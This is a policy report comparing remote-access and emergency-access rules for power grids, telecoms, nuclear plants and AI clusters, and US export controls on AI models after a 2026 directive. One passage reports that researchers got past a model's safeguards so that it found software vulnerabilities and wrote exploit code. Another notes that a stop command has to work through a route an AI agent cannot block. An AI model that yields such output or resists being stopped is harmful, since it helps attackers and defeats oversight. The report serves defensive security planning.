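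The utility must be able to see and end these sessions, but it does not have to watch them continuously. Other NERC standards require an identity check and a seven-year criminal history check before a person receives access. Utilities must remove remote access within 24 hours of dismissing someone. They must also record successful and failed logins and keep those records for at least 90 days, but these rules do not require the full command logs an investigator would want.

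NERC defines interactive remote access as access by a person. An AI agent that connected on its own might count as a machine-to-machine connection, which does not require an Intermediate System or multi-factor login. If the agent belonged to a vendor, the utility would still have to be able to see and cut off its connection.

Smaller sites had much weaker duties until CIP-003-9 took effect on 1 April 2026. If a low-impact site allows vendors to connect remotely, the utility must now be able to identify and disable that access and detect malicious traffic. It does not have to use an Intermediate System or multi-factor login. Small sites matter because one supplier may serve many of them. A company that remotely controls 100 wind farms of 50 megawatts each could switch off 5,000 megawatts, more than three times the usual threshold for a medium-impact plant.

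FERC (2026) approved a further standard, CIP-003-11, because of the risk of a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems. It adds controls to authenticate remote users and protect their login information. The same day, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards that make it easier for utilities to run several virtual computers on one machine. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their start date as 1 April 2028.

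| Standard | Main subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005-7 | Remote access to high-impact and many medium-impact systems | In force |
| CIP-005-8 | The same rules, revised for virtual computers | Approved; starts 1 April 2028 |
| CIP-003-9 | Vendor access to low-impact sites | In force since 1 April 2026 |
| CIP-003-11 | Authentication of remote users at low-impact sites | Approved; starts later |

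FERC's order on low-impact sites became effective on 26 May 2026, but utilities continue to follow CIP-003-9 until the new standard's own start date.

The revised standards also change how utilities obtain exceptions. CIP-005-7 requires the remote-access controls "where technically feasible", and a utility whose equipment cannot support them needs approval for an alternative. The new texts use the phrase "per system capability", which a utility could apply without asking first. FERC was concerned about this but accepted the lighter paperwork, and told NERC to maintain oversight of the alternatives and keep them consistent. NERC also allows departures from some of its rules in defined emergencies.

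### Telecoms in Britain and India

Britain makes finer distinctions between countries. The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 cover tools that monitor a telecoms network in real time or analyse the content of its signals. Providers must ensure that nobody can access these tools from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and must not store them there. Providers that store them in any other foreign country must identify and reduce the resulting risks.

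The regulations also require a provider to be able to run its network, if necessary, without people, equipment or data outside the United Kingdom. A British company can therefore use administrators in India, but must be able to manage without them. This requirement prepares providers for something login checks can't prevent, which is that a war, a cable failure or a foreign government's order can suddenly make an offshore team unavailable. Keeping a capable team in the UK also reduces the savings from offshoring.

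A government code of practice from December 2022 sets out how larger providers should protect privileged access, wherever the administrator is. It calls for dedicated workstations, multi-factor login and temporary permissions tied to a specific task. When an outside company administers the network, the provider should control what that company's accounts can do. The code isn't binding, but the regulator, Ofcom, takes it into account and can ask providers to explain why they haven't followed it. The regulations require providers to keep records of access to their most security-critical functions for at least 13 months. Ofcom can fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover for breaching its security duties.

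India's Unified Licence, the standard agreement between a telecoms operator and the Department of Telecommunications, allows remote access from abroad only from approved foreign locations and only through approved locations in India. The department decides on the locations after consulting the security agencies. Equipment suppliers may never access lawful interception systems or the content of calls. The licence also requires the heads of network operations and security to be Indian citizens who live in India.

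India's telecom licences require operators to give the authorities a live copy, or "mirror image", of remote sessions at the Indian end and to keep a complete audit trail for six months. A Protocol in New South Wales could include similar safeguards, but India writes them into every licence. As with Microsoft's digital escorts, the live copy is useful only if the person watching understands the work. It also creates another place where an intruder could read sensitive commands. India is replacing these licences with authorisations under its Telecommunications Act of 2023, which may carry the same duties.

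### Nuclear plants and Lithuania's solar farms

The main US rule on cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009 and does not mention remote access. It requires a plant's operator to provide "high assurance" that computers involved in safety, security and emergency response are protected against cyberattack. Each operator submits a security plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the approved plan becomes part of its licence.

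The NRC's restriction on remote administration is in its guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes a network divided into levels. Data can flow out of the most protected levels but not back in, so a remote engineer could read a temperature but could not send a command to change it. The guide is not strictly an obligation, because operators can propose another design that gives equivalent protection. This one-way design resembles RAND's proposal to use data diodes for finished AI models.

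A companion rule, 10 CFR 73.56, requires access authorisation for anyone who could harm a plant's safety, security or emergency response by electronic means. Authorisation involves a background investigation and a psychological assessment. The rule expressly includes people who could cause such harm remotely, so contractors with that ability must be vetted even if they never enter the plant. The operator must have its security programme reviewed at least every 24 months by people independent of those who manage it, and the NRC carries out its own inspections.

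Lithuania was more concerned about equipment makers. Owners of solar plants, wind farms and batteries often let the manufacturer monitor and control the equipment over the internet, and Chinese companies make much of this equipment. In November 2024 Lithuania's parliament amended the electricity law to bar companies from countries that the national security strategy names as threats, including China, from remotely controlling installations above 100 kilowatts. The rule applied to new installations from May 2025, and existing ones had until May 2026 to comply.

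Owners can keep their Chinese equipment if they prevent the manufacturer from controlling it. This is much cheaper than replacing the equipment, but malicious code already in it could remain. The restriction also depends on identifying who really controls a company, since a manufacturer could offer the same service through a subsidiary elsewhere in Europe. The 100-kilowatt threshold covers installations far smaller than NERC usually regulates, which makes sense if one manufacturer can reach thousands of them at once.

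### The rules compared

Companies must keep logs for at least 90 days under NERC's standards, six months in India and 13 months in Britain. Google discovered Ding's main theft about 19 months after it began, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period under any of these rules would have deleted the records of his first uploads by then.

| Rule | Who is bound | Does location matter? | Who may grant an exception | What is logged | Who audits |
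|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales licences | Five electricity network operators | Yes; control must be from within Australia | The CISC, through a Protocol | No session log in Appendix B; a Protocol may require one | An independent auditor approved by IPART, every year |
| NERC standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | No | NERC's regional bodies, where a control is not technically feasible | Successful and failed logins, for 90 days | NERC's regional bodies |
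| UK telecoms regulations and code | Telecoms providers, except the smallest | Yes; four countries may not reach monitoring tools | Ofcom considers reasons for not following the code | Access to security-critical functions, for 13 months | Ofcom |
| Indian Unified Licence | Licensed telecoms operators | Yes; only approved locations | Department of Telecommunications, after consulting security agencies | Complete audit trail, for six months, and a live copy | The operator arranges audits; the government can inspect |
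| US nuclear rules | Operators of nuclear power plants | Not by country; the recommended design blocks incoming commands from anywhere | NRC | As each plant's approved plan requires | Independent reviewers every 24 months, and NRC inspectors |
| Lithuanian electricity law | Solar, wind and storage installations above 100 kilowatts | Yes; the controlling company's country matters | Owners may keep the equipment if they block the manufacturer's control | The ban concerns control and does not depend on a session log | Lithuanian authorities |

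## How is emergency access granted and closed again?

Getting approval, checking identity and finding a competent supervisor all take time, and some repairs cannot wait. A rule without exceptions can prolong an outage while someone who could fix the fault waits for permission. But if exceptions are easy to get, staff will use them whenever the normal route is slow, and an attacker can invent an emergency to get in. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance what counts as an emergency, how much access it allows and what ends that access.

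### Overseas support as a last resort

Network operators in New South Wales face this problem because some of the people who understand their systems best work abroad. Endeavour Energy's *Submission on IPART's review of electricity network operators’ critical infrastructure licence conditions* (2024) gives the example of its network management software, which is supplied by Schneider and developed by a team in Serbia. Schneider's main competitor, GE, also provides support from outside Australia, so changing suppliers would not help much. Many software companies offer "follow-the-sun" support, in which teams in different time zones take turns. A ban on foreign engineers may therefore matter most at night, when the team on duty is likely to be overseas.

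Essential Energy's *IPART Review of Electricity Network Operators Critical Infrastructure Licence Conditions* (2024) accepts the ban on foreign control as long as exemptions remain available for emergencies in which direct vendor support may be necessary as a last resort. Operators agree these written exemptions, called protocols, with the CISC.

The same submission shows how exceptions can become routine. Essential Energy had a number of Protocols for IT systems that kept data overseas or let people there access it. It found relying on the Protocols so uncertain that it was planning to replace several systems, at significant expense to its customers. On IPART's recommendation, the energy minister has since removed the licence's rules on bulk personal data, which privacy law already covered. Essential Energy had expected this change to make some replacements unnecessary. When a rule interferes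 with ordinary work, changing it is better than repeatedly granting exceptions.

Essential Energy also objected to draft wording that seemed to forbid any connection that would let someone abroad even read network data. IPART dropped the word "access" from that part of the condition, although another part still allows access only from within Australia. Separating reading from control is useful in an emergency, because a distant expert can often diagnose a fault from the readings while someone local makes the repair.

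Endeavour Energy asked for clear guidance on how to agree a Protocol. IPART declined to specify a process because it prefers conditions that set outcomes. An operator that starts negotiating after a fault probably won't have a Protocol within hours, so it needs one before the fault occurs. Essential Energy's licence, which IPART enforces, also requires a business continuity plan for managing disruptions. The plan could set out who may call the overseas vendor and when.

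### What NERC suspends in an emergency

North American utilities don't have to negotiate this kind of exemption, because NERC's standards already contain one. NERC (2017) calls it a CIP Exceptional Circumstance (CIP stands for critical infrastructure protection). The situation must affect safety or the reliability of the grid, and it must involve or threaten to involve at least one of eight conditions, or something similar:

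- a risk of injury or death;
- a natural disaster;
- civil unrest;
- an actual or imminent failure of hardware, software or equipment;
- a cybersecurity incident that requires emergency assistance;
- a response by emergency services;
- the use of a mutual assistance agreement, under which utilities lend each other repair crews;
- a large-scale shortage of available staff.

ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2023), a column from one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, gives examples of what the definition does not cover. A utility cannot invoke an exceptional circumstance to let an air-conditioning technician do routine maintenance without an escort. It also cannot invoke one for a security test it left too little time for, or for logs it failed to keep because it bought too little disk space. The column's advice is not binding. Its list of suspended duties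 comes from the 2018 versions of the standards, but NERC's *CIP-004-7*, the current personnel standard, still contains the exceptions for training and authorisation.

| Duty | Suspended in an emergency? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity training before access | Yes |
| Authorisation of each person's access according to need | Yes |
| Escorting visitors and logging their visits | Yes |
| Keeping security logs for 90 days | Yes |
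| Testing a new high-impact system for weaknesses before use | Yes |
| Rules for temporarily connected laptops and storage devices | Yes |
| Background check | No |
| Removing remote access within 24 hours of a dismissal | No |
| Jump host, encryption and multi-factor login for remote sessions | Not among the areas ReliabilityFirst lists |

The last row matters most for remote administrators. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025) summarises the remote-access duties, which include being able to see and disable a vendor's active sessions. In an emergency, a utility can therefore admit a vendor's engineer without the usual training or authorisation, but the engineer still appears to have to connect through the jump host. This seems sensible, because training an outsider can take hours, whereas a utility can set up the jump host beforehand and use it in any emergency.

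The exemption from keeping logs is harder to justify for remote access. A utility without logs from an emergency will struggle to find out what an outsider did, and it will have had less chance than usual to vet that person. ReliabilityFirst recommends recording every action taken during the response, but a record that staff write from memory is weaker evidence than a command log.

If a storm damages a substation, a neighbouring utility may send a crew whose backgrounds the local utility has never checked. ReliabilityFirst acknowledges that the local utility will have to grant access, although the standard does not strictly permit it, and advises the utility to report the violation afterwards. NERC's draft *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2023) proposes extending the exception to background checks, on the grounds that utilities can't require checks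 on first responders before letting them into a site. The proposed exception also covers electronic access, which first responders such as firefighters hardly need. It is part of the revisions for virtual computers that take effect in April 2028.

NERC's definition would exclude many faults in AI training. A failed storage server could cost a developer a lot of money without endangering anyone or interrupting a public service. A developer that copies the definition must decide whether financial loss alone can justify emergency access and, if so, how large the loss must be.

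### The parts of an emergency procedure

An emergency procedure needs at least ten parts, and each can fail in its own way.

| Part | What to settle in advance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which measurable faults count, such as a run stopped for 30 minutes | Staff stretch a vague trigger to cover an inconvenience |
| Declaration | Who may declare an emergency, with deputies for nights and holidays | The engineer who wants access also declares the emergency |
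| Sealed credentials | Where the emergency passwords and security keys are | Nobody has tested them and they no longer work |
| Scope | Which machines and commands each credential covers | One credential opens everything |
| Time limit | How long access lasts and who may extend it | Extensions become automatic |
| Live observer | Who watches the session and can stop it | The observer is busy helping with the repair |
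| Automatic closure | What ends the session if nobody acts | It interrupts a repair halfway through |
| Changed credentials | Which passwords and keys to replace afterwards | A temporary account survives |
| Review | Who compares the commands with the declared fault | The people who used the access review themselves |
| Notice | Which authority or customer to tell, and how soon | Fear of blame makes staff avoid declaring emergencies |

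A sealed credential is a password or security key for an account that nobody uses in normal work. The organisation can keep it in a safe, inside an envelope that shows if anyone has opened it. The organisation should also set up an alarm that alerts the security team within seconds if anyone logs in to the account without a declared emergency.

ReliabilityFirst accepts that a utility may declare an emergency before it starts, as when a hurricane is approaching, or even after it has ended. Late declarations make sense for a crew that has spent the night dealing with a damaged substation. They are riskier for remote access to a computer, because an engineer who has broken the rules could look for an emergency to excuse the breach. Declaring an emergency takes a minute or two, so a developer can reasonably refuse to open the account until someone has declared one.

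ReliabilityFirst advises utilities to formally end an emergency only after they have returned to normal operations and then found and fixed any weaknesses the emergency left behind. Any breach a utility discovers after that may need a separate report to the regulator. This gives the utility a good reason to clean up thoroughly, but also a reason to keep the emergency open longer than necessary. A developer can avoid this conflict by closing emergency access as soon as the repair is finished and continuing the review afterwards.

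If the crew used shared passwords, ReliabilityFirst says that the utility should reset them afterwards. NERC's ordinary deadlines for changing passwords are too long for an AI cluster to copy. When someone who knows a shared password to a high-impact system leaves, the utility has 30 days to change it, or until 10 days after operating conditions that require a delay have ended. NERC explains that some equipment must restart before it accepts a new password, and a utility may want to avoid restarts during extreme heat or cold. Changing a cluster's emergency credentials shouldn't require a restart, so staff can do it the same day.

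Automatically cutting the connection when time runs out could leave a server unusable if it is in the middle of a firmware update. The jump host can instead block new commands at that point, let an approved update finish and then disconnect. The session still needs a hard limit, because an attacker could start a command designed never to finish.

The organisation should also count how often it opens emergency access. Two uses a year suggest real emergencies, but use twice a week suggests that normal access takes too long to get or the conditions for emergency access are too loose.

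### Splitting a key among several holders

Anyone who opens the safe could use the credential inside without anyone else's approval. Multi-party approval normally prevents this, but the approval software may also have failed. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, enforces the same rule mathematically. It divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of holders must combine theirs to recover it.

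Suppose that the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The organisation picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a straight line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11

"Mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The first holder receives f(1), which is 10. The second receives f(2), which is 2 (the remainder of 13), and the third receives f(3), which is 5 (the remainder of 16). The organisation then deletes the secret and the slope.

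Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can calculate the slope and work back to the secret at x = 0.

| Holders | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 mod 11 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Second and third | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which equals 7 mod 11 |
| First and third | 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 6 mod 11; over two steps, 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

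One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but every possible secret from 0 to 10 has a slope that fits this point. If the secret were 4, the slope would be 6. An attacker could try all 11 possibilities, so real systems use numbers dozens of digits long. To require three holders, the organisation uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

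The numbers chosen affect both availability and security. Suppose each holder independently has an 80% chance of answering the phone at night and a 0.1% chance of being under an attacker's control.

| Holders needed | Chance that enough holders answer | Chance that an attacker controls enough holders |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 90% | 3 in a million |
| Two of five | 99% | 10 in a million |
| Three of five | 94% | 1 in 100 million |

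Requiring three of five holders does better than requiring two of three on both counts, but the organisation must find and train two more people. The figures are too optimistic if all the holders use the same phone network or attend the same staff event.

Secret sharing protects the key only until the holders combine their shares. The machine that combines them then has the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine can copy it. The organisation should therefore use an isolated machine, replace the key after each use and issue new shares. A dishonest or careless holder can supply an incorrect share, which produces the wrong key. Collecting more shares than the minimum can help reveal the error.

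RAND's highest security level rules out a recovery key for the weights themselves. A developer can still split the credentials that open storage hardware or stop a training run, since neither task requires the weights.

### Why Meta's engineers had to go to the data centres

Emergency credentials are useless if the route to the machines has failed too. On 4 October 2021, the services of Facebook (now Meta) were unreachable over the internet for about six hours.

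BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* summarises Meta's explanation of the outage. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network connecting the company's data centres. A defective audit tool failed to stop the command, which disconnected the backbone. Meta's systems then automatically withdrew the routes to its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses. BTW Media notes that this account comes from Meta, not an independent investigation. However, ThousandEyes' *Facebook outage analysis*, which uses measurements from outside the company, found signs of trouble before DNS failed.

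Facebook (2021) explains why the repair took so long. The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools that engineers normally used to investigate outages. Both their ordinary network access and the out-of-band network, a separate connection meant for such situations, were down. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. Activating the secure access procedures took extra time.

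A training cluster could have the same problem. Its emergency jump host might depend on the main DNS servers, or the emergency account might use the identity system that has just failed. Staff may keep the key holders' phone numbers in a chat program they can't open. The badge readers on the doors may rely on a database in another city.

An independent route would have its own network link and its own accounts, with addresses and phone numbers kept on paper at the site. It would also give attackers another way in. One compromise is to leave the link unplugged until two people at the data centre connect it, provided they can get through the doors without the main network. The organisation should test the route by switching off DNS and the identity system during a planned exercise and seeing whether the team can still get in, because checking that a password works on a normal day wouldn't reveal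 whether access depends on those systems.

### A storage fault at night

In a hypothetical case, a storage server in Ohio fails at 2 a.m. and stops a training run on 10,000 chips. The on-call engineer can't identify the fault. The only available expert works for the storage supplier in Munich, where it is 8 a.m. The expert could probably fix the fault remotely in two hours, whereas an American colleague would need ten hours to reach the site.

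Assuming each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the idle cluster costs $30,000 an hour. Waiting for the American would cost $300,000 and the remote repair $60,000, so opening access would save $240,000.

Suppose the quickest solution would give the expert full rights on the server, including the ability to copy the unencrypted weights. If the model is worth $200 million, close to the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, the expected loss equals the saving when the session adds a 0.12% chance of theft. Nobody can estimate the risk from an unfamiliar engineer, laptop and supplier that precisely. The training cost also excludes any harm a thief could do to others with the model. Full access is therefore hard to justify, even at $30,000 an hour.

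The developer does not have to choose between full access and a ten-hour wait. It can open the storage hardware without opening the weights:

1. The on-call engineer requests an emergency declaration. A security officer from another team checks that the fault is real and looks for signs of an intruder.
2. The key service stops releasing the keys for the checkpoints on that server. The run has already stopped, so this costs nothing.
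3. The network blocks all outgoing traffic from the server except the repair session.
4. Local staff send the expert the error logs, after checking that they contain no passwords. This may be enough to identify the fault.
5. If it isn't, the expert connects through the jump host for up to two hours, with access only to the diagnostic commands. A storage engineer in Ohio watches and can end the session.
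6. Local staff install any new firmware themselves, after checking the supplier's signature and testing it on a spare server.
7. The session closes, and staff change the emergency credentials. They compare the checkpoints with hashes kept elsewhere before the key service releases the keys and the run resumes.

This design works only if the encryption happens outside the storage server. If the computing machines encrypt each checkpoint before sending it, the storage server never handles readable weights. If the server encrypts and decrypts the files, malicious firmware installed during the repair could copy the weights once the keys are restored. A firmware signature wouldn't prevent this if an attacker controlled the supplier's signing system. The developer has to decide where encryption happens when it designs the cluster, because it can't move the encryption during an emergency.

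The expert, or someone using the expert's laptop, could still destroy the checkpoints. If the developer has a separate copy from the previous day, it would lose at most about 24 hours of work, worth $720,000 at the same price. By the same rough arithmetic, opening access would be worthwhile if the chance of sabotage were below about one in three. That is much easier to judge than whether the risk of theft is above 0.12%.

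Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle would cost $300,000 an hour, so managers would be under much more pressure than at a smaller cluster to give the expert whatever he asked for. The model they were training would probably also be more valuable. This is a good reason to set the scope of emergency access beforehand, when no money is being lost.

### Emergencies that call for closing access

Fixing a fault usually requires giving someone access they do not normally have. Responding to suspected theft requires removing access that someone normally has, and a safety shutdown falls between the two.

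| Emergency | Open | Keep closed or shut |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Diagnostic access to the failed machine | Weights, encryption keys and outgoing traffic |
| Safety shutdown | The power to stop jobs or switch off servers | Reading the weights and restarting the run |
| Suspected theft | Logs and affected machines, for a few investigators | Outgoing traffic, active sessions and suspect accounts |

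In a safety shutdown, staff stop a model or an AI agent that is behaving dangerously, or switch off servers because the cooling has failed. They need to act quickly but don't need to read the weights. A developer could let any on-call engineer stop a run alone and require two people to restart it. A malicious or mistaken engineer could then cause an expensive interruption, but the developer could resume the run from a checkpoint. If an AI agent is the problem, the stop command also has to work through a route the agent can't block.

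Suspected theft leaves even less time. A thief could copy out the model in the earlier example in about 13 minutes, so a committee that meets within the hour would be too late. NERC's 24-hour limit for removing a dismissed employee's remote access would be far too long. The security officer on duty needs authority to cut outgoing traffic immediately, even on incomplete evidence. This does little harm on a training cluster, which has no customers, but it causes an outage on a cluster that answers customers' requests. There the officer might first limit traffic from the suspicious machines.

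Cutting network traffic should generally come first because it stops the copying whichever account the thief is using. The team can then end the sessions, suspend the accounts and replace the credentials. It should save the contents of a server's memory before switching the server off, since switching it off erases that evidence. Suspending every administrator at once may also lock out the team's own investigators, so they need separate accounts in an identity system that the intruder hasn't reached.

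The hardest cases look like faults but may be attacks. RAND warned that an intruder can disrupt a service in the hope that staff will lower their defences to restore it. NERC's definition includes both equipment failures and cybersecurity incidents, so a utility may relax its authorisation rules while an intruder is still inside. A developer facing an unexplained fault can open diagnostic access to the failed machine while blocking its outgoing traffic and locking the keys. It should keep those restrictions in place until someone outside the repair team has confirmed the cause, because an intruder who has lost access may call the helpdesk and report an urgent fault.

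## Which laws already limit foreign or offshore access to AI models?

No general American or European law requires AI developers to keep control of their systems inside the country, though New South Wales requires this of its network operators. AI developers are instead subject to export controls, a defence statute, a rule on personal data and several new AI laws. Most of these protect something other than model weights, and those that mention weights contain little about who administers them or from where.

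### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States, such as Ding, do not count as foreign persons.

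Whether a release needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. BIS publishes a list that gives each controlled item a classification number and shows which destinations require a licence. Companies can send most unlisted technology to most countries without a licence.

Not all access counts as a release. In a 2016 rule cited in Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it reveals nothing. A foreign engineer who restarts a storage server learns nothing about the weights on it, so there is probably no release. If the engineer opens a checkpoint and copies it, that is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. An engineer who has permission to open the checkpoint but never does has only potential access. Security teams usually worry about what an administrator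 could do, so they will list many more accounts as risky than an export lawyer would.

Under the regulations, a company that would need a licence to release a technology to someone also needs one to give that person a password or decryption key that it knows will unlock the technology. Sending encrypted technology abroad is generally not an export if only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt it and the sender does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A developer could therefore keep encrypted checkpoints in a foreign data centre whose technicians have no keys. Having different administrators manage the storage and the keys, which is already good security practice, helps meet the decryption condition.

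The deemed export rule applies when a foreigner receives technology. A foreign administrator who deletes every checkpoint receives none, so the rule does not cover sabotage or loss of service.

### The withdrawn rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly concerned chips, but BIS's official summary also describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, which received their own classification number, 4E091. Models with published weights were exempt.

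The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. The model in the earlier examples has 1 trillion parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

BIS also wanted cloud providers to watch for weights leaving the country through their customers. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a new "red flag", a warning sign that companies should investigate. It applied when an American cloud provider trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then transferred the weights to that subsidiary.

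Companies never had to comply with the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS began to rescind it on 13 May 2025, two days before its licence requirements would have applied, and told its officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed most of it, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

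BIS no longer has an entry for model weights on its control list. Sanctions and rules on military users can still block a particular transfer, and BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by sending it a private letter. It sent such a letter five months before it removed the entry.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

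Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says the letter ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this covered the company's own foreign employees, even those inside the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

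The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Its other models kept working. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

An employer should find it easier to identify its foreign staff, because it has already checked their papers. But it would also have to find every account through which they could reach the two models, including test environments, storage and any AI agents they run, and 90 minutes is a short time to do that. A technology control plan would already have listed much of this access. Green-card holders may have been a further complication. Anthropic and the press wrote of "foreign nationals", but Harvard Law Review interprets the letter as using the definition in the regulations, which excludes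 permanent residents. Anthropic has not publicly explained how it treated green-card holders, or what happened to foreign engineers who maintained the servers that stored the weights.

According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carries a Reuters report, the government's reason was what Lutnick called an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. Both accounts can be true, since a letter can describe a risk without including evidence for it.

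Anthropic later tested other models on the task from the Amazon report. All of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and others can easily repeat the test.

A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal also linked the order to growing concern in Washington about insider threats and the theft of model weights. The order was poorly suited to those problems. Someone who bypasses Fable's safeguards gets answers the model should have refused, but does not get the weights, and cutting off customers did not make the weights harder to steal.

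### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

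The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the licence requirement also applied to a Canadian, although the section concerns named countries such as China and Russia.

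A larger difficulty is whether someone who types a question into a chatbot receives an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. A Fable user does not see the weights, architecture or code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

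Commerce might reply that access to a model amounts to a slow release, because users can extract much of its ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form in which a computer runs a program, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release just because they can be used for distillation. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories use distillation successfully.

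The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they explained how to make a controlled item. This avoids the argument over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not identify any such answers or items.

Commerce's position was therefore strongest for the few foreign employees who could read the weights, but nearly everyone the order affected was a customer, and its position was weakest for them. A narrower letter about weights would have been easier to defend, but Commerce would still have had to treat weights as controlled technology while declining to enforce the only rule that classified them that way.

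Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so Anthropic regained its models before any court had ruled on the question.

### How the restrictions ended

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. In a letter of 26 June, it exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government. Mayer Brown says the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

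The letter exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. For four days, a foreign employee of Anthropic could apparently use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, although both ran on the same underlying model.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

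Anthropic also accepted conditions, which include detecting and dealing with security risks and cooperating with the government, according to DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the company must report malicious activity involving its models and that Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement. None of the published conditions concerns who may administer the servers or read the weights.

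BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could presumably send another such letter just as quickly. A developer that wants to keep operating under one needs an up-to-date record of the citizenship and residence status of everyone who can access each model, and a way to suspend access for only some of them.

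### The ban on access to Pentagon cloud systems

The defence bill that President Trump signed in December 2025 bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Defense Department's cloud systems. Congress was responding to Microsoft's use of digital escorts, and the word "indirect" extends the ban to engineers who send commands through someone else. The act also requires the department to brief Congress regularly on how well the controls work.

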